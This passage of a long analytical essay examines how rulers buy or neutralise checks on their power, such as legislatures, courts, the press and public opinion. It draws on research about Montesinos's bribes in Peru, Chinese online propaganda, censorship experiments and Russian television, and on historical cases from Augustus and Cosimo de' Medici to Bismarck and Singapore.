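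The regime was more careful with offices that controlled budgets. Turovsky's *Inside or Outside the System* follows 33 regional governors who won office between 1993 and 2001 as Communists or with Communist support. By 2012 only six were still governors. Five had joined the ruling party, United Russia, and the sixth had declared his Communist membership "frozen". The Kremlin kept some opponents off the ballot and, after it replaced elections with appointments, declined to reappoint others. Often it didn't need to act. The governors depended on federal money and couldn't pay for what they had promised, so voters turned against them. In the regional legislatures, which mattered less, the authorities often gave Communists a few leadership positions, though in some regions they shut the party out almost completely.

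A party's good behaviour doesn't guarantee its safety. The Moscow Times (2026) reported in February on a clampdown affecting the Communists in Altai, one of their strongest regions, where they won 24 of the 68 seats in the 2021 regional elections. An expert on Russian elections told the paper that the clampdown was directly connected to the coming vote. The Kremlin had not commented, but it has previously denied that criminal cases against politicians are political.

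### The price of a congress, a court and a television channel

People who pay bribes rarely keep receipts, but Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, kept hundreds. He also made the people he bribed sign contracts and filmed them taking his money, so that none of them could expose him without being ruined too. McMillan and Zoido used these records, along with court and congressional evidence, to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000 (*How to Subvert Democracy*, 2004).

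Montesinos ran death squads, blackmailed people with secretly filmed sex tapes, and had more than $200 million in overseas accounts. On his own tapes he claims to act from a "vocation of service to the nation". Although he was not benign, his records are the best available evidence of what it costs to buy the institutions that check a government. Throughout the period, Peru had elections, an opposition, courts and private television, all in working order on paper.

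| | Whom he bought | Typical monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 17 of 69 opposition members | $5,000–20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Courts | selected judges, including Supreme Court justices | $5,000–10,000 for senior judges | about $250,000, a guess from partial records |
| Television | all five private broadcasters and one of two cable news channels | $500,000–1.5 million for each of the three largest | over $3 million |

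These totals add up to roughly $3.5 million a month, or about $1.50 a year for each of Peru's 28 million people. They exclude newspapers, state advertising and favours such as help with lawsuits. Montesinos's agency could still afford the payments. His bookkeeper said that by 2000 it was taking in $8 million to $9 million a month.

Montesinos could buy control of Congress cheaply because he needed few extra votes. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to join it, two more than necessary, and paid another five to stay in their own parties and inform on their colleagues. With 63 votes, the government would keep its majority if any one member defected. In Dal Bó's model, votes cost almost nothing in this situation. Montesinos paid far more, perhaps because publicly switching parties damages a politician's reputation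 however the vote goes.

Judges were cheap to bribe for a different reason. A 1995 reform had created "provisional" judges whom the government could dismiss, and within two years they made up 73 per cent of the judiciary. Montesinos also had some power to steer lower-court cases to friendly judges, and on the Supreme Court he needed only three votes out of five. Fujimori had already taken away the job security that would have let a judge refuse, so the low price doesn't show that courts are a weak check in general.

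Montesinos spent about ten times as much on television as on either politicians or judges. This was partly because television owners are richer than judges, although these owners were heavily in debt. McMillan and Zoido think bargaining power mattered more. Montesinos could do without most congressmen, but he needed every widely watched channel because any one of them could expose him, so each owner effectively had a veto. There was also more at stake with television, because politicians and judges restrain a government mainly when the public can find out what it has done. On this basis, McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check Peru had. The bribes show what Montesinos feared most, though their size also depended on how badly the recipients needed the money.

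The Peruvian government could punish television owners who refused its money, so it probably paid them less than a buyer who could offer only money would have. Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of the second-largest channel, said he had turned down $19 million for a government veto over his news programmes. After the channel reported that intelligence agents had been tortured for talking to the press about their own service, the government stripped Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not legally own a television channel, and a compliant judge gave control of his to minority shareholders who supported the government. The other owners knew this when they negotiated their contracts.

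Montesinos did not buy one cable news station, Channel N. It had only tens of thousands of subscribers, and he may have thought it harmless. In September 2000, opposition congressmen obtained a tape, stolen by his bookkeeper, that showed him paying congressman Alberto Kouri $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos ordered the channels he had bought to play it down. Channel N showed it repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without subscriptions. The other channels soon broadcast it too, and Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

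The tape did so much damage partly because the government was already in trouble. Growth had slowed, and that spring's blatantly rigged election had led to protests. In Ukraine, secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma came out the same year and thousands demonstrated, but he stayed in power. Peruvians might not have seen the tape at all if Montesinos had been able to buy Channel N. Its owner, the newspaper *El Comercio*, was in an unusually good position to refuse. The paper was founded in 1839, one family had controlled it since 1898, and it was financially sound, unlike several of the outlets Montesinos bought.

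## How is public opposition persuaded, distracted or kept uninformed?

Most islanders hold no office and own no newspaper, but together they could vote the governor out or protest in the harbour square. She may not need to pay them if they think well of her, are busy with something else, or never hear what she has done wrong.

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes explained why this kind of power is hard to see by distinguishing three dimensions of power. In the first, two sides openly disagree and one wins, as when the governor's budget passes despite the farmers' objections. In the second, one side keeps the question from coming up. For instance, the assembly might never schedule a debate on the harbour revenue. In the third, the powerful shape what other people want, so that they don't feel aggrieved.

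Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring Indiana steel cities. East Chicago passed controls in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. Gary depended on a single company, U.S. Steel. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power kept the issue off the political agenda for years, although it did little open lobbying.

The third dimension is the most controversial because anyone who uses it has to say what people would want if nobody had influenced them. An outsider who thinks the islanders are mistaken about their own interests may be wrong. The islanders might like the governor because of the clinics. It helps to compare people who have had access to independent information with similar people who haven't, as studies in Russia and China have done.

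### Looking competent

In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue that many recent dictators rely less on fear than on a good reputation. In their theory, the public can't directly observe whether a ruler is competent, but a small, educated minority can. If the public concludes that he is incompetent, it overthrows him. An incompetent ruler therefore tries to silence the minority by censoring them or paying them off, and uses propaganda to blame bad results on outside conditions.

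Guriev and Treisman call this minority the "informed elite", but its members needn't be elites in the sense used so far, since they can't remove the ruler themselves. He pays them only to keep quiet.

Keeping people silent costs money that could otherwise raise living standards, by which the public partly judges the ruler. The theory therefore predicts that this method works best in moderately developed countries. In poor countries repression is often cheaper, while in very modern ones too many people are well informed for the ruler to silence them all.

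If dictators have moved from ruling by fear to ruling by reputation, they should have become less violent. Guriev and Treisman collected data on leaders who came to power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years.

| | Earlier group | Took office in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in the peak year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
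| Accused of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

The last group has only 32 leaders, but the fall in killings is even steeper excluding leaders who faced civil wars or major insurgencies. Better reporting can't explain the fall either, because human rights groups document more abuses than they used to, which should make recent rulers look worse.

Guriev and Treisman looked in leaders' speeches for more direct evidence that rulers had replaced violence with a good reputation, since less violence doesn't show this. Words about violence made up 1.41 per cent of the speeches of seven openly repressive dictators, including Stalin and Franco, but only 0.51 per cent of those of five "informational autocrats", including Hugo Chávez and Lee Kuan Yew. The second group talked about the economy more than twice as much as the first and sounded much like elected leaders. But both groups were small,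 and the leaders were chosen partly because their speeches were available.

In the Gallup World Poll, graduates and non-graduates in countries with a free press give similar answers when asked whether their country's media have a lot of freedom. As censorship increases, graduates become less likely than others to say yes, by up to almost 8 percentage points. In authoritarian states, graduates also approve of the leadership less than other people do, but this isn't the case in well-established democracies.

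Both results fit the theory. But graduates may also want different things from a government, so their lower approval doesn't prove that they know more about its competence. The gap in perceived press freedom is better evidence, because the graduates are closer to the truth on that question.

Censorship damages a ruler's reputation if the public notices it. Guriev and Treisman describe how Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary withheld state advertising from critical radio stations, which left them vulnerable to takeover by its allies. Elsewhere, governments have charged opponents with stealing street art and illegal elk hunting. Rulers can also return to open force. Turkey detained tens of thousands of people after the 2016 coup attempt, and Russia, one of the theory's main examples, has jailed its critics much more openly since invading Ukraine in 2022.

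### The price of a story

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) presents a formal model of why paying journalists to keep quiet is harder than it looks. Suppose reporters on the island obtain documents showing that the governor has badly mismanaged the harbour fund. The story would bring in 1 million in extra sales and advertising, split equally among the newspapers that print it. If all three of the island's newspapers print it, each earns about 333,000.

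The governor has to pay each paper at least 1 million for its silence, not the little over 333,000 she might hope to pay. If two papers accept, the third can print an exclusive and earn the full million, so an editor who believes the others have sold out will refuse anything less. Silencing all three therefore costs her 3 million, three times what the story is worth to the whole industry.

If staying in office is worth 4.5 million to her, she can afford to silence up to four papers, but not five. Obstacles to payment also protect the press. If bribery laws and the risk of exposure mean that she must spend 2 million to deliver a benefit worth 1 million, she can afford only two papers. In general, she buys silence when

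n × τ × a ≤ r,

where n is the number of outlets, τ is what it costs her to deliver one unit of benefit, a is the value of an exclusive, and r is the value of staying in office.

Any one newspaper can end the silence by publishing, so each has a veto. Each of Peru's television owners also had one, unlike the members of Dal Bó's assembly.

A government can reward a newspaper's owner without a bribe, through policies that help the owner's other businesses. Besley and Prat note that the FIAT group, which also made cars, controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers until 2003. Limits on Asian car imports, subsidies for new cars and road building could all benefit the group, and Italy had each of these policies at some point after the Second World War. A minister could please such an owner without ever mentioning a newspaper. Owners with no other business are harder to reward in this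 way.

Besley and Prat's model assumes that if one outlet prints the story, every voter learns of it. In practice, a small paper's scoop may reach few voters unless larger outlets repeat it. A long list of independent papers can also be misleading. In a version of the model where outlets choose how much to spend on investigation, only the best investigators are worth buying, and the rest investigate less thoroughly.

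Besley and Prat's evidence from 88 countries is consistent with their model. Where the state owned at least 30 per cent of the newspaper market, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. But long-serving rulers have more time to acquire newspapers, and Besley and Prat warn against reading the figures as cause and effect.

### Changing the subject

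Almost anyone can publish on social media, so a government can't pay every source to keep quiet. But it can delete posts, as China does, and add its own.

*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) examines 43,757 posts from 2013 and 2014, found in leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. Government employees wrote nearly all of them. The paper used the emails to test a belief that journalists and scholars had held for years, that China paid people to argue with the government's critics online while posing as ordinary citizens. These people were known as the "50 cent party", after the rumoured payment per post, but there was no sign that anyone received that payment.

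In a random sample of 200 posts, none argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country. King and colleagues estimate that about 80 per cent of all the leaked posts were what they call cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, inspiring quotations and thanks to revolutionary heroes. Most of the rest offered uncontroversial praise or suggestions.

The posts came in bursts. More than 18,000 appeared around the Tomb Sweeping festival, when people honour the dead and have often protested. After riots in the Xinjiang county of Shanshan, the district office reported creating hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi's "China Dream". King and colleagues conclude that the aim was to distract people from events that might bring crowds onto the streets. Officials also had to show their superiors that they had completed their assignments, which may explain some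 of the bursts.

To see whether Zhanggong was typical, the researchers looked for similar accounts in 100 other counties and again found mostly cheerleading. They then sent the owners of suspected accounts a friendly message asking whether they had experience of guiding public opinion. Of those who replied, 59 per cent said yes, as did 57 per cent of the known propagandists from the leak, compared with 19 per cent of a group of ordinary users.

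Their estimate of 448 million such posts a year across China is less certain, because it assumes that the rest of the country produces as many per internet user as Zhanggong and its province. King and colleagues also could not measure how much the posts distracted people. About one in 178 posts on commercial sites was of this kind, though the bursts would have been more noticeable.

### Free access, few readers

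A government can also benefit if people don't look for information they could find. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, studied this in an experiment with about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. They set aside 331 students who already had software for getting past China's internet censorship. They randomly chose two-thirds of the others to get a premium version of such software free for 18 months, and the rest were the control group.

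According to the 2018 draft by Chen and Yang, only 55 per cent of the students given software to bypass censorship, without further encouragement, activated it. When other students won a free account with a Chinese video service, 86 per cent activated it within a week. Among the unencouraged students who actively used the software, fewer than 5 per cent regularly read foreign news. The active users spent their time on sites such as Google and YouTube.

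Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters describing the blocked news sites, but the newsletters had little effect. For the next two months they ran four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for an answer that students could find on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. Students who had activated the software were soon spending 5.6 minutes a week on the site. They kept reading after the quizzes ended, and at the end of the experiment about 23 per cent of the encouraged group paid to renew their access.

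Reading the news also changed the students' beliefs. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, reports that newly exposed students trusted the government 21.3 per cent less and were 64 per cent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. But they were no more likely to plan to protest.

Chen and Yang conclude that students showed little interest at first because they underestimated how useful the blocked news would be. Since they had never read it, they had little way of knowing its value. Fear probably wasn't the reason, because $2.50 would hardly have made a frightened student visit a banned site. Blind faith in the government wasn't the reason either, since about 69 per cent of students said at the start that they did not completely trust the central government, and the figure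 was almost the same when the survey concealed individual answers.

The news also didn't spread far. When one student had learned about a censored event from a foreign site, a roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. These were students at selective universities, so other Chinese citizens may respond differently. Even so, the experiment suggests that censorship can remain effective despite many gaps if few people want to use them.

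### Another channel in Russia

Russia's 1999 parliamentary election shows how much independent news can matter when people do watch it. Only one national television channel, NTV, was independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population couldn't receive it. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared results in areas with different access to the channel. They argue that, after controlling for measurable differences between areas, access was largely a matter of chance.

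NTV reduced the government party's vote share by an estimated 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined share of the main opposition parties by an estimated 6.3 points. It also lowered turnout by an estimated 3.8 points, so not everyone it turned against the government voted for another party.

The 2009 working paper by Enikolopov and colleagues also followed individual voters and found that those who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition, even after accounting for how they had planned to vote a month earlier. The effect was smaller for people who knew more about politics or had other sources of news, and larger for pensioners, who watched more television.

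Many voters hadn't settled on a party. In the survey data published by Enikolopov and colleagues, 11 per cent of respondents who stated a preference planned to vote for Unity, the new pro-government party, but 28 per cent later reported voting for it. People sometimes misremember voting for a party that did well, but the gap is large. One broadcaster would probably matter less in a country with older parties and more independent channels. Television soon posed less of a threat to the Russian government. By 2006, Besley and Prat noted, state-controlled companies owned every national broadcaster.

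### If the propagandist believes it

Guriev and Treisman's incompetent ruler knows that he is incompetent, but the governor may sincerely believe that she is doing well, and she may be right. If she is sincere, her propaganda is easier to produce and more convincing, because she doesn't need to coordinate a lie and her staff have less to leak. She can also think of silencing her critics as protecting the public from misinformation, because she believes they are wrong.

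Besley and Prat's model can show what the islanders lose when the governor controls the press, even if she is competent. Suppose they start out 60 per cent confident in her, and a free press would expose an incompetent governor half the time. If a free press finds nothing, their confidence should rise to 75 per cent, because some incompetent governors would have been caught by then. If she controls the press, they can't learn anything from the lack of bad news and should stay at 60 per cent, so a competent governor who silences the press deprives them of evidence in her favour.

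The governor may also deceive herself. An insincere propagandist knows which claims are false, so he can change course when things go wrong. If the governor believes her own message and her newspapers only repeat it, she may not learn that the harbour fund is empty until the dockworkers go unpaid.

### Doubts about mass persuasion

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than most accounts of propaganda suggest. He thinks we evolved to be careful about what others tell us, comparing claims with what we already believe and considering who is making them and why. On this view, propaganda mostly succeeds when it matches what people are already inclined to think. Nazi radio broadcasts, for example, appear to have increased antisemitism where it was already strong and to have backfired where it had historically been weak.

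Campaign research supports him. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American elections. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

Some of the Chinese evidence also fits Mercier's view. Few of the fabricated posts were meant to change anyone's mind. Most of the students in Beijing already said they did not completely trust the government, despite years of official news. Mercier also argues that people err more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad, which could help explain why the students ignored foreign newspapers until they had a reason to try one.

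But his argument is much stronger against persuasion than against censorship, because islanders can judge the governor's speeches but not documents that no newspaper has printed. The American results also come from campaigns in which voters usually heard from both sides, so each side's advertising competed with the other's. In Russia, many voters had no independent channel, and access to one lowered the government's vote by almost nine percentage points. All this evidence predates AI systems that can argue with each person individually, which may be more persuasive than a leaflet or a television advertisement.

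## Which rulers governed this way, and what did they intend?

The island governor is invented, but real rulers have governed in much the same way. Augustus in Rome, Cosimo de' Medici in Florence, Otto von Bismarck in Germany and Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore all rewarded people who might have opposed them, kept older institutions running and gave ordinary people things they wanted. All four also used force, and Augustus did so with great brutality. Historians still disagree about what each of them intended.

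### Augustus

In 44 BC a group of senators stabbed Julius Caesar to death, fearing that he would make himself king. His adopted son Octavian spent the next fourteen years fighting for control of the Roman world, and took the name Augustus in 27 BC. The people most able to stop him were senators with armies or a following, like Caesar's killers, and the soldiers, who had often changed sides for money. Rome's poor could also riot when grain ran short.

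Tacitus, in *The Annals*, written about a century after Augustus died, describes how Augustus won over the soldiers with gifts and the people with cheap grain. After years of civil war, almost everyone also welcomed peace. The surviving nobles found that the more readily they obeyed, the more wealth and office they received. Augustus could then gradually take over the work of the senate, the magistrates and the law without opposition.

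Augustus also wrote his own account of his career, *The Deeds of the Divine Augustus*, usually called the *Res Gestae*, for public display in Rome. It lists his payments in sesterces, which add up to roughly the following for each group.

| Who benefited | What he paid for | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and veterans | Land, discharge payments, a victory bonus and a fund for future veterans | 1,550 million |
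| Citizens in Rome | Six cash handouts between 44 and 2 BC, one of them under Caesar's will | 500 million |
| The state treasury | Four transfers from his own money | 150 million |

As a group, the soldiers received about three times as much as the citizens, and the gap between an individual soldier and an individual citizen was wider. A Roman who collected all six handouts received 1,980 sesterces over 42 years. Cassius Dio writes in his *Roman History* that when soldiers later complained about their rewards, the state set the payment on discharge at 12,000 sesterces for a legionary and 20,000 for a member of the emperor's guard.

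The *Res Gestae* gives no total for what Augustus spent on the nobles. An appendix mentions gifts to friends, and to senators too poor to meet the property qualification for their seats, and calls this spending "beyond counting". A senator who kept his seat this way owed his rank to Augustus. Suetonius reports in *The Life of Augustus* that Augustus also shamed some unworthy senators into resigning, but let them keep their distinctive dress, their good seats at the games and their places at public banquets.

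In 27 BC Augustus announced that he was returning the state to the senate and people. In Dio's account, senators shouted for him to rule alone until they forced him, "as it was made to appear", to accept. The senate resumed its work and Romans went on electing magistrates every year, but Augustus kept the provinces where most of the army was stationed. He also held the powers of a tribune, an office created to protect ordinary citizens, so he could veto any proposal. The historian Pat Southern, in a text reprinted by Facts and Details, calls the result a republic in name only.

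Augustus was careful about titles and refused the dictatorship in 22 BC. He wrote that after 27 BC he had more influence than anyone else but no more official power than his colleagues in each office. In 24 BC, he promised every citizen in Rome 400 sesterces but would not let officials post the announcement until the senate approved it. According to Cassius Dio, the senate then freed him from any obligation to obey the laws.

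Octavian won his first consulship in 43 BC, sixteen years before the settlement, by marching on Rome at the age of nineteen. When the senate hesitated, one of his centurions showed the hilt of his sword and said, "This will make him consul, if you do not." Later that year, Octavian and his two partners in power, Antony and Lepidus, published lists of citizens whom anyone could kill for a reward. Suetonius says that Octavian at first resisted the plan, then carried it out more harshly than the other two and put his own guardian on the list.

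Tacitus writes that Augustus met so little opposition because the boldest men had already died in battle or in the purge, so he had to win over only the survivors. He remained cautious with them. His first act after the settlement was to double his bodyguard's pay, and Suetonius repeats a story that Augustus wore armour under his tunic and kept ten strong friends around his chair while revising the senate's membership. When he died there were 25 legions, or about 150,000 men, according to the notes to *Monumentum Ancyranum*, an edition of the *Res Gestae*.

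Ancient writers disagreed about Augustus's motives. Tacitus reports two opinions that Romans voiced around the time of his funeral. Some said that civil war had forced him to use methods that nobody can use decently, and that rule by one man was the only cure for a divided country. Others said that duty was a pretext, and that as a young man greedy for power he had bribed veterans, deceived his allies and brought a bloody peace.

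Suetonius says that Augustus twice thought of restoring the republic, once after defeating Antony and once during a long illness. He stayed in power because he decided that retirement would be dangerous for him and popular government would be dangerous for the state. He also said in an edict that he hoped to be remembered as the author of the best possible government. We can learn little from senators' praise of him because, as Edward Gibbon wrote in a passage quoted on Sententiae Antiquae's page about Augustus, it was dangerous to trust his sincerity and more dangerous to seem to distrust it.

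Augustus died of natural causes in AD 14, aged 75, when few living people could remember the republic. The reign of his successor, Tiberius, began with the murder of Agrippa Postumus, Augustus's grandson and a possible rival. Consuls and senators hurried to swear loyalty, and Tacitus says that Tiberius stored up their words and glances to use against them later. Whatever Augustus had intended, he had left his powers to a man whom Tacitus thought cruel, and nobody had the means to take them back.

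### Cosimo de' Medici

Fifteenth-century Florence was a republic whose citizens distrusted powerful men. Its government, the Signoria, had nine members who served for only two months, and officials drew their names by lot from bags containing the names of eligible citizens. *Florentine politics and the ruling class, 1382-1407* (2014) describes the traditional account, in which a narrow group of families had dominated the city in practice since 1382. Some historians think this account neglects the sincere republican ideals of the time. Either way, the gap between the city's constitution and its politics existed before Cosimo.

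Cosimo de' Medici's main opponents were a group of leading Florentine families headed by Rinaldo degli Albizzi. In 1433 they had Cosimo, the city's most successful banker, arrested and banished. He later noted that while in prison he had paid the head of the Signoria, the city's governing council, 1,000 florins and would gladly have paid 10,000 or more to get out of danger. The Signoria's members were chosen by lot, and a year later a friendlier group was drawn. They recalled Cosimo, and Albizzi fled.

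Cosimo's supporters received loans, jobs, business partnerships and marriages into his family's circle. Some of the loans had a direct political use. A citizen behind on his taxes could not take up public office, so by lending him the money to pay them, the Medici could restore his right to serve and earn his gratitude.

In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434* (1993), Padgett and Ansell examined how these relationships became a political party. They used Dale Kent's history of the period to record nine kinds of tie between elite families, including marriages, trading links, shared property, bank jobs, loans and friendships. They added data on each family's wealth, neighbourhood and social standing, and compared the Medici party with its opponents from 1427 to 1434.

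Cosimo's opponents were closely connected to one another, largely through marriage. Most of his followers had few ties to each other and were connected through the Medici. The Medici married into old patrician families, often from other parts of the city, but did business with newer families nearer home, so these two sets of followers had little contact.

Suppose six families each have a tie to the Medici and none to one another. Each of the fifteen possible pairs would have to communicate through the Medici, even if the two families wanted to plot against Cosimo. If all six had married into each other's families, they could make plans without him, and no one of them would clearly be in charge.

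The opposition's dense network made it harder to mobilise, because each family had many equals to consult and many relatives to worry about. When Albizzi called his allies to arms in September 1434, some stayed at home. Palla Strozzi, one of the richest men in Florence, appeared with a couple of servants and then left. The Medici side mobilised much more reliably.

A map of relationships can't show by itself that those relationships decided the outcome. The lottery might have produced a hostile Signoria in 1434, and the data omit ties that left no trace in letters or tax records. Padgett and Ansell also trace the centralisation of power to a failed class revolt in 1378–82 and the cost of the wars of 1424–33. In their account, networks determined who benefited from these events.

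After 1434 the Signoria still met and the lottery continued. But the *accoppiatori*, the officials who put the names in the bags, could now limit them to a few men the regime trusted. Cosimo headed the Signoria only three times, for two months each. Foreign princes ignored the men drawn by lot and went to his house to discuss policy.

Cosimo needed force only occasionally. The new government banished Albizzi and dozens of his allies in 1434, and later extended many of the sentences. When citizens tried to restore a freer lottery in 1458, Cosimo, as usual, let someone else take the lead. The regime summoned the population to the main square and surrounded it with soldiers, and the crowd approved new powers.

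Cosimo de' Medici's motives have puzzled people ever since. He rarely gave speeches, and he tended to answer petitioners with "Yes my son, I shall look into that." Vespasiano da Bisticci, a bookseller who knew him, wrote that when Cosimo wanted something, he made it look like someone else's idea. When Neri Capponi, another leading citizen, asked him to speak more clearly, Cosimo replied that Capponi should learn his language.

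Padgett and Ansell call this "robust action", behaviour that serves several purposes at once and keeps future options open. If Cosimo paid a neighbour's tax debt, it could be a kindness, an investment or a way to buy a vote, and he never had to say which. People who wanted his help had to guess what would please him and then do it. Robust action also let him seem impartial, because he appeared only to be answering requests. A ruler who openly pursues his own interests has trouble judging other people's disputes.

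Machiavelli, writing about sixty years after Cosimo's death, attributed both the good and the evil in recent Florentine history to the Medici family's deep and ruthless scheming. Padgett and Ansell think instead that the party formed around Cosimo before he had any plan to take over the state, and that he realised what it could do only during the war with Milan. They even doubt that he had a single set of aims behind his roles as banker, father and politician. Cosimo's silence is compatible with both accounts, since a patient schemer would also have kept quiet and let others act for him.

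Cosimo's spending doesn't settle what he intended either. His grandson Lorenzo calculated that the family spent 663,755 florins on buildings, charity and taxes between 1434 and 1471. Vespasiano says that Cosimo paid for the monastery of San Marco because he felt guilty about how he had earned some of his fortune. That may be true, but the monastery also displayed his wealth and piety to the whole city.

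After Cosimo died in 1464, Florence officially named him father of his country. His family survived challenges in 1465–6 and 1478 but fell from power in 1494, according to the Reviews in History review of *A History of Florence, 1200-1575*. They returned with Spanish troops in 1512, were driven out again, and became hereditary dukes in the 1530s, ending the republic whose forms Cosimo had carefully kept.

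### Bismarck

Bismarck, chancellor of the German Empire from 1871 to 1890, had less power than the others. The emperor could dismiss him, and he needed the Reichstag, the elected parliament, to pass laws. Nearly all men over 25 could vote, so the growing industrial working class could elect many of his opponents. The Social Democrats were organising those workers, and he regarded the party as a threat to the monarchy.

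Bismarck made no serious attempt to buy off the Social Democrats' leaders. In a parliamentary speech reprinted by beersandpolitics.com, he insisted that he had never done business with a Social Democrat, though he praised Ferdinand Lassalle, a pioneer of the German labour movement, as a man worth talking to. He tried to win over the workers without recognising their party, which Gamson would call pre-emption.

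Workers gained three kinds of insurance. Under the sickness law of 1883, workers paid two-thirds of the contributions and employers one-third. A sick worker received medical care and half his pay for up to thirteen weeks, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Health insurance!*. The accident law of 1884 made employers pay for injuries at work. A third law, in 1889, added disability and old-age pensions. *The origin of statutory retirement insurance*, from the same museum, notes that the old-age pension started at 70 and that many workers did not live to collect it.

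The payments were modest, but they were a legal right, unlike charity or the governor's yearly grant to her auditors. A worker could draw sick pay and still vote for the Social Democrats. The insurance therefore did little to co-opt him, if the test is whether someone can still oppose the giver and bear the consequences.

The Reichstag kept real power over the details. Bismarck had no dependable majority and had to abandon parts of his plan, according to the German History in Documents and Images introduction to *Kaiser Wilhelm I's Royal Proclamation on Social Policy*, which announced the programme in 1881. He had wanted the state to pay towards accident insurance so that workers would feel indebted to it, but parliament refused. Theodor Lohmann, the official who drafted much of the legislation, reported that Bismarck cared less about the insurance than about the employers' associations that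 would run it, which he hoped might one day share power with the Reichstag or replace it.

The government used force first. From 1878 the Anti-Socialist Laws banned the Social Democratic party's organisations, meetings and newspapers. Over twelve years the authorities imprisoned about 1,500 people and expelled some 900 from their home towns. The one large gap in the laws was that Social Democrats could still stand for the Reichstag as individuals and speak there.

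In 1880 Bismarck said, with unusual openness, that one of his aims was to give people without property "the conservative state of mind" that comes from being entitled to a pension. The Mises Wiki, a free-market advocacy site, quotes the remark in *Otto von Bismarck*. Historians who emphasise this aim see the insurance as a political weapon. Jacobin's *Why the Early German Socialists Opposed the World’s First Modern Welfare State* (2019) goes further and attributes the programme more to "calculated malevolence" than to kindness.

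Another reading is that Bismarck's paternalism was sincere. He was a Lutheran landowner who believed that masters had duties to their dependants, and he defended the laws as practical Christianity. In *Bismarck’s Reichstag Speech on the Law for Workers’ Compensation*, from 1884, he denied that the measure was a socialist fad and claimed credit for his government. Later that year he admitted to the Reichstag that even these modest reforms would not exist without the Social Democrats and the fear they inspired. This suggests that he would not have acted on duty alone, though he may still have believed in it.

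The policy failed in its immediate purpose. The Social Democrats won 6.1 per cent of the vote in 1881, before any of the insurance laws passed. Their share rose to 9.7 per cent in 1884, 10.1 per cent in 1887 and 19.7 per cent in 1890, when they won more votes than any other party. That year the Reichstag refused to renew the Anti-Socialist Laws, and the new emperor, Wilhelm II, forced Bismarck to resign.

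It's hard to say how much the insurance slowed the party down, if at all, because the working class was growing fast and the bans may have won the party sympathy. The insurance laws also helped the movement in a way Bismarck had not planned, because workers elected most of the board members of local sickness funds, and Social Democrats used those posts to gain experience and find jobs for activists. By 1914, sixteen years after Bismarck's death, the party he had tried to destroy was the largest in parliament. Some historians argue that the state did win the workers over in the long run, since the party had become steadily less revolutionary and voted that year to fund the war.

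### Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew and his successors

Singapore was still a British colony when Lee's People's Action Party (PAP) won the election of 1959. Lee, a Cambridge-educated lawyer, depended on left-wing allies such as Lim Chin Siong, a trade unionist who was much better than he was at drawing crowds of Chinese-speaking workers. In 1961 the party's left wing broke away to form the Barisan Sosialis, leaving Lee with a bare majority. The Barisan was the only organisation that could plausibly have beaten him in an election. In later decades, a challenge was most likely to come from able professionals who might lead an opposition, and from voters who might tire of the government.

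Housing was the most important benefit for voters. In 1960 about 9 per cent of the population lived in public housing. The government built more than 50,000 flats in five years, and today almost four in five residents live in public housing, mostly as owners with a 99-year lease. Lee wrote in his memoir *From Third World to First* (2000) that he had noticed voters in capital cities tended to oppose the government of the day, and that he thought people who owned their homes would make the country more stable. Bismarck had a similar hope for pensions, but a flat is worth far more than a pension that starts at 70.

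Families kept their flats whichever party they voted for, but during the 1997 election campaign Lee's successor, Goh Chok Tong, said that areas that supported the PAP would be upgraded first. This gave voters in opposition districts a reason to worry about the value of their homes.

Singapore's economy also grew by around 9 per cent a year in the first quarter-century after independence in 1965. Income per person rose from about US$500 in 1965 to about US$90,000 in 2024, without adjusting for inflation. Nobody can know how Singapore would have developed under a different government, but many voters credited the PAP with this growth.

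The party treated recruiting talented people as one of its main tasks. It identifies promising doctors, lawyers, officers and civil servants and invites them to tea, which is in effect a job interview. Goh himself ran the state shipping line before entering parliament in 1976. Since 1994 the government has tied ministers' pay to the incomes of top private earners, and even after a cut in 2012 the prime minister's salary was S$2.2 million a year. The government defends this as a way to attract good people and prevent corruption. The high pay also means that anyone able to lead an opposition is likely to get a better offer from the party first.

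Singapore has kept its parliament and courts, and it holds regular elections with honest vote counts. But the rules have helped the ruling People's Action Party. Since 1988 most members of parliament have run in teams, and the team with the most votes in a district takes every seat, so a party that wins 55 per cent of the vote in a five-member district gets all five. Each team must include a candidate from an ethnic minority, and the government says this is the reason for the system. Opposition parties complain that they struggle to find enough credible candidates to fill a team.

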